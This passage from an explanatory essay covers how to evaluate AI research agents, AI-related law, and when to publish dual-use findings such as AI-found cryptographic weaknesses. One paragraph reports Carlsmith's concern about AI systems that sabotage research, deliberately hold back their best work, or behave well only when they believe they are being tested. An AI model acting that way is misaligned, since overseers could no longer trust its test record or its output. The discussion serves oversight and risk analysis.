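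Output-focused evaluation is easiest when a single number measures success, in what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research. The haulage company, for example, can measure fuel use without understanding the routing method. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but experiments and mathematical checks still help. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, is the hardest because people have little to rely on except thinking about the argument.

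In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems where fixes could be judged by a benchmark rather than a person's opinion. On these problems, giving the agents human researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. Liu and colleagues found that scripted human advice helped a great deal, but their system also had to choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. Human review time is probably better spent on choices like these than on suggesting changes that a reliable test can rank.

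For process-focused evaluation, the haulage company could test its two models on 200 old routing problems whose answers it knows but the models have never seen. If they solve 190 correctly, the company has some reason to trust them on similar problems. It has much less reason to trust them with battery chemistry, or after replacing either model with a new version. A good record on easy jobs also doesn't show that the models can recognise when a job is too hard for them.

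Process checks are weakest against a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Carlsmith considers AI systems that might deliberately sabotage research or hold back their best work. A clean record would then be weak evidence, and people would need strong checks on the output itself or some way to detect the deception. Even without deception, a failure can be hard to trace through many agents. Ding and colleagues cite tests in which leading models identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. The company should save the intermediate results in a form that people can inspect, because a transcript may be too long and confusing for anyone to find the cause.

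### What the law requires

No general law requires a person to review every result that passes from a research model to a building model. Legal duties depend on what the product is and who uses it.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. Organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't list ordinary route planning as a high-risk use, but software that assigns work to drivers according to their individual behaviour could qualify, so adding a small feature like this might change the company's duties.

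The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the start date of the requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moves the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act exempts AI systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development. A research model built only for laboratory use could qualify, but a general-purpose model sold for many uses wouldn't qualify just because one customer does research with it. The exemption also doesn't cover a high-risk AI product that comes out of the pipeline and later goes on the market. Chemical and product-safety laws, rather than the Act, apply to a battery additive because it is not an AI system.

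In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued nonbinding draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the guidance, a company should state the exact question the model will help answer, then assess the risk based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company should then plan tests to match that risk, carry them out, record the results, and decide whether the model is good enough for that use. The guidance excludes AI used only to discover drugs, so it wouldn't cover the choice of TNIK as rentosertib's target. It could cover a model that predicts which trial patients need closer monitoring for side effects.

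The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless, so a signed review is not in itself a defence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The company can also be liable for defects introduced by later updates under its control. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

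The directive doesn't treat information alone as a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a research model's report on a routing method. It would cover software built from that report and sold to other haulage firms. If a false statement in the report led to a crash, an injured driver's claim under the directive would most likely be against the company that sold the software.

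## Deciding whether to publish a result that other models could misuse

Publishing a report can do harm even if nobody has turned it into a product. Suppose the haulage company's research model finds a flaw in a vehicle-tracking system that thousands of hauliers use. Anyone who understood the flaw could see where every loaded van is parked. If the company publishes the report, other hauliers can protect themselves, but a thief can also paste it into a building model and ask for a program that finds the vans.

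### Readers who no longer need the skill

Until recently, the thief would have needed to understand the report and know how to program. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, and that computers have separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim based on years of practice. Later, "script kiddies" with little knowledge ran attack tools that others had written. With an AI model, an attacker may not need to find a ready-made tool.

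Suppose 10,000 people read the tracking report and one in 1,000, or ten people, would like to misuse it. If only one reader in 200 can write the program, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.05, or about a one-in-20 chance that there is anyone. If a model can write it for every reader, the number is ten. Without a model, the number was probably even lower than 0.05, because Schneier thinks that long professional training also teaches people not to do harm, which is why so few doctors are murderers.

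Schneier offers no measurements, and building models still failed to reproduce many papers in the tests that followed PaperBench. But the thief can keep trying, and will know the program works when it shows a van. If each attempt has an independent one in ten chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

Defenders gain the same ability. A haulier with no programmers can ask a model whether the flaw affects its vans and how to fix it. Schneier doubts that developers can remove the harmful knowledge from a model and keep the helpful part, because the knowledge needed to find and repair a flaw is enough to exploit it.

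### Five questions

Before it publishes, the company should ask, in this order:

1. What could someone build from this result, and how much harm could it do?
2. What would they still need that the text doesn't give them?
3. Who could supply the missing part, including any AI model?
4. How soon would others find the same result?
5. How long does a defence take?

Applying the tests in this order saves work, because if nobody could build anything harmful from the result, the company can publish without applying the rest. If an attack also needed a machine that nobody owns, publishing would be fairly safe for now. The tracking flaw passes neither test, because the thief lacks only a program, which a building model could write in an afternoon.

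The company then has to compare two lengths of time. Let *D* be how long the defence takes if everyone knows the details, *S* how long it takes if only a few people know them, and *R* how long it takes someone hostile to find the flaw independently. If building the attack takes almost no time, then

exposure after publishing = *D*,

exposure after withholding = *S* − *R*, or zero if *R* is longer than *S*.

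Withholding gives the shorter exposure when *R* is greater than *S* − *D*, that is, when secrecy delays the attackers by more than it delays the defenders. Suppose the repair takes six months if the flaw is published and eight if it is kept secret, and a thief would need five months to find the flaw alone. Publishing leaves the vans exposed for six months, and withholding leaves them exposed for three. If the secret repair takes 12 months instead, withholding leaves the vans exposed for seven months, so the company should publish.

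The harm from a month of exposure depends on how thieves learn of the flaw. After publication they all know about it, while after an independent discovery perhaps only one gang does. But hauliers who have never heard of the flaw won't be watching for that gang.

The company could also release the result in stages, by telling the maker of the tracking system privately, warning hauliers that a flaw exists, and publishing the details once the flaw is fixed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. A fixed date matters because without one the maker can put off the repair indefinitely.

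### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Encryption forces anyone without the key to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind both. The US standards agency NIST has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and organisations are gradually moving to them.

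In 2026 Anthropic published several attacks on cryptography that AI had found, and withheld others. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses the July results in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). The lattice result concerns mathematics behind some of the new cryptographic standards.

| Finding | Published? | What an attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, July | Yes | Users to attack, since HAWK was only a candidate standard |
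| Better attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, July | Yes | A way to attack the full cipher |
| Quantum attack on certain structured lattices, 30 November | Yes | A quantum computer of enormous size |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use, made known in December | No | Outsiders don't know |

The pattern fits the questions about what is missing and who could supply it. No model can supply a quantum computer, so publishing the lattice result gave attackers very little, while cryptographers could study it. There was also a good reason to publish early. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Green argues that the best possible time for AI to become good at attacking new algorithms is while organisations are still moving to them. At that stage, organisations can still change their plans if a new standard turns out to be weak.

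The withheld findings differ because they concern systems people already use. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can remove them. The companies said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and there is no immediate threat to the public.

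They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected cryptography and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies don't explain how the safeguards will distinguish an attacker from an engineer testing an employer's system, who may ask nearly the same questions. As with the screening proposed for Scientist AI, the safeguards cover only questions that people ask the companies' own models.

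### Applying the questions to the withheld weaknesses

Outsiders can't say what someone could build from the findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses only weaken some mathematical assumptions or defeat a system completely. Cryptographers call a system broken if it is weaker than they expected, even if the weakness doesn't help an attacker. Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would call the system broken because the new attack is about 270 million times as fast, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it.

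The joint statement gives some evidence of how soon others could find the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months, so a third with a similar model may well do the same. But the companies don't say whether they found the same ones, and they have withheld the dates, which would be the best evidence of how quickly one discovery followed the other.

The defence is slow because it means replacing cryptography in browsers, servers, bank cards and machinery. American and British authorities had set a goal of finishing by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and their critical systems earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports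 that US national security systems face a deadline of 1 January. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards.

Suppose someone hostile finds a practical attack six months after the joint statement. A company that finishes moving to new encryption at the end of June 2027 is exposed for less than a month, while one that keeps to the 2031 goal is exposed for about 43 months. Neither company can protect messages that spies have already recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. New encryption protects only what people send after they install it, so every month of delay leaves more messages for adversaries to collect.

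### Publish the details or wait?

Schneier wants the findings made public. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, reports his view that security comes from disclosure rather than vagueness. He expects other researchers to reproduce the findings soon with unrestricted AI, and thinks some may already have done so. Publication would at least let independent experts judge how serious the problem is.

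Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who worked on such systems at Apple and Cloudflare, favours a delay. He accepts that there are signs others could reproduce the work with existing AI, but thinks temporary secrecy can still give defenders time and reduce the harm. He and Schneier broadly agree about rediscovery but disagree about whether defenders can use the time without knowing the details.

With an ordinary software flaw they often can't, because someone has to see the flaw to repair it. Here the replacement already exists, so an engineer can install a post-quantum standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one. That makes *S* much closer to *D*, so Sullivan has the stronger argument for now.

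Knowing the details would still help engineers decide what to replace first and whether the replacement is worth the risk. Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the government's advice surprised him, because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, so AI might find more weaknesses in them. One answer is to combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to defeat both. The NSA's new guidance allows this, which a commentator Schneier quotes calls a reversal of its earlier advice.

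On 2 December the NSA and two other government agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but that industry and government should upgrade quickly. The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA also described the discoveries as part of a "significant threat", a phrase highlighted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). The two messages are consistent if the danger is a few years away and the upgrade takes years, but many readers heard only one of them.

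The agency may want more than careful disclosure. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times story, it asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. One argument for this is that a result nobody has found can't leak, and fewer people with access means fewer chances of a mistake. If each of 200 people has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 20 people, it is about 10%.

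In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordination with security agencies and says that disclosure may have to wait while people assess a discovery and prepare a defence. But she opposes pausing or slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived attempts to break it, and a pause would stop friendly attempts but not hostile ones.

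This argument is a good one, though its supporters have their own interests. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which quote the argument in their joint statement, would rather not have regulators restrict their research. The argument would be weaker if only two companies could make such discoveries and both could keep them safe, but Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones that can make them.

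### The cost of telling people half the story

The warning revealed part of what the companies had withheld. The NSA told operators which older methods to look for, and cryptographers compared that list with the methods the NSA had left out. Several concluded that the hidden weakness affects P-256, an elliptic curve that many websites use. Schneier later said that a reliable source had told him the same. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed it. If they are right, anyone with a capable model now knows where to look, so *R* is shorter than before the warning.

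The missing details also caused alarm. NIST's one statement on the matter named no algorithms. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. People online still speculated that banks were days or weeks from disaster, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that organisations will now cause outages in important systems by rushing a change they should plan and test.

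Soghoian also objects that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in whether such weaknesses are kept secret. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may gain from a weakness that everyone else would like repaired, though Soghoian doesn't claim that it knew about these ones. A workable compromise would be to show the findings to a group of independent cryptographers under a confidentiality agreement, let them publish an opinion on how urgent the danger is, and set a date for releasing the rest.

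### When word of the PHP flaws leaked

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers. The maintainers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026), but word had leaked early, so they and the researchers lost control of when the flaws became known. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

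By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK found that no one had reported mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

As feared, someone built a working attack within days, but the wave of break-ins that people also feared had not happened by then. Five days is a short time, though, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. The precautions may also be why so little happened. The case gives Schneier some support, since it suggests that a leak need not be a disaster when a fix is ready and people install it at once. It is less reassuring about cryptography, where the equivalent of installing the fix takes years.

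### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In biology, an attacker who has the text of a paper and a model to explain it may still lack the practical skill to carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of a virus laboratory's work.

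Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people versus five. Those with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

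That interval ranges from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. So few people finished the series that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The models it tested are also well over a year old. The trial does show that a model can answer biology questions well without making a beginner competent at the bench, where much of the skill isn't written down.

This makes it especially important in biology to ask who could do the laboratory work that a novice can't. A trained biologist already has the skill, and a commercial laboratory might do the work for someone who doesn't. The harm could also be far greater than the theft of a van, and vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than a software fix. A research group with a dangerous biological result therefore has reason to withhold the details even if it thinks few novices could use them.

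### How much time withholding buys

Safeguards on commercial models don't restrict people who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers to stop work on breaking cryptography, and Schneier expects this to help only "for a few months", until open models catch up. In July he had written that groups of small open models were already as good as the leading ones. If that were true of cryptography, withholding results would achieve almost nothing, but his more recent estimate fits better with the fact that the weaknesses were found with unreleased models.

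Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best released models by about three months on average. The lag behind an unreleased model is longer by however long the developer keeps that model private. An average over many benchmarks is a poor guide to any one narrow skill. A patient attacker can also make up for a weaker model by running it many more times.

Finding a result is usually harder than building from it. An open-weight model that could not have discovered an attack may still be able to program it from a clear paper. Withholding the paper therefore delays attackers who rely on open models until those models can discover the attack themselves, even if they could already have built it from the paper.

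Suppose an open model takes nine months to find the weakness, and organisations can move 5% of their systems to new cryptography each month. They will have moved 45% by then. If they begin with hospitals, banks and power stations, the other 55% may be systems whose failure would matter much less. Keeping the details secret will not help organisations that spend those nine months waiting for them.

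The haulage company's decision is easier. The maker of the tracking system can probably repair it within weeks, so the company should tell the maker at once, agree on a publication date, and advise other hauliers to switch off location sharing overnight in the meantime. It should also restrict access to the research model's working notes, because a thief could use them instead of the report.
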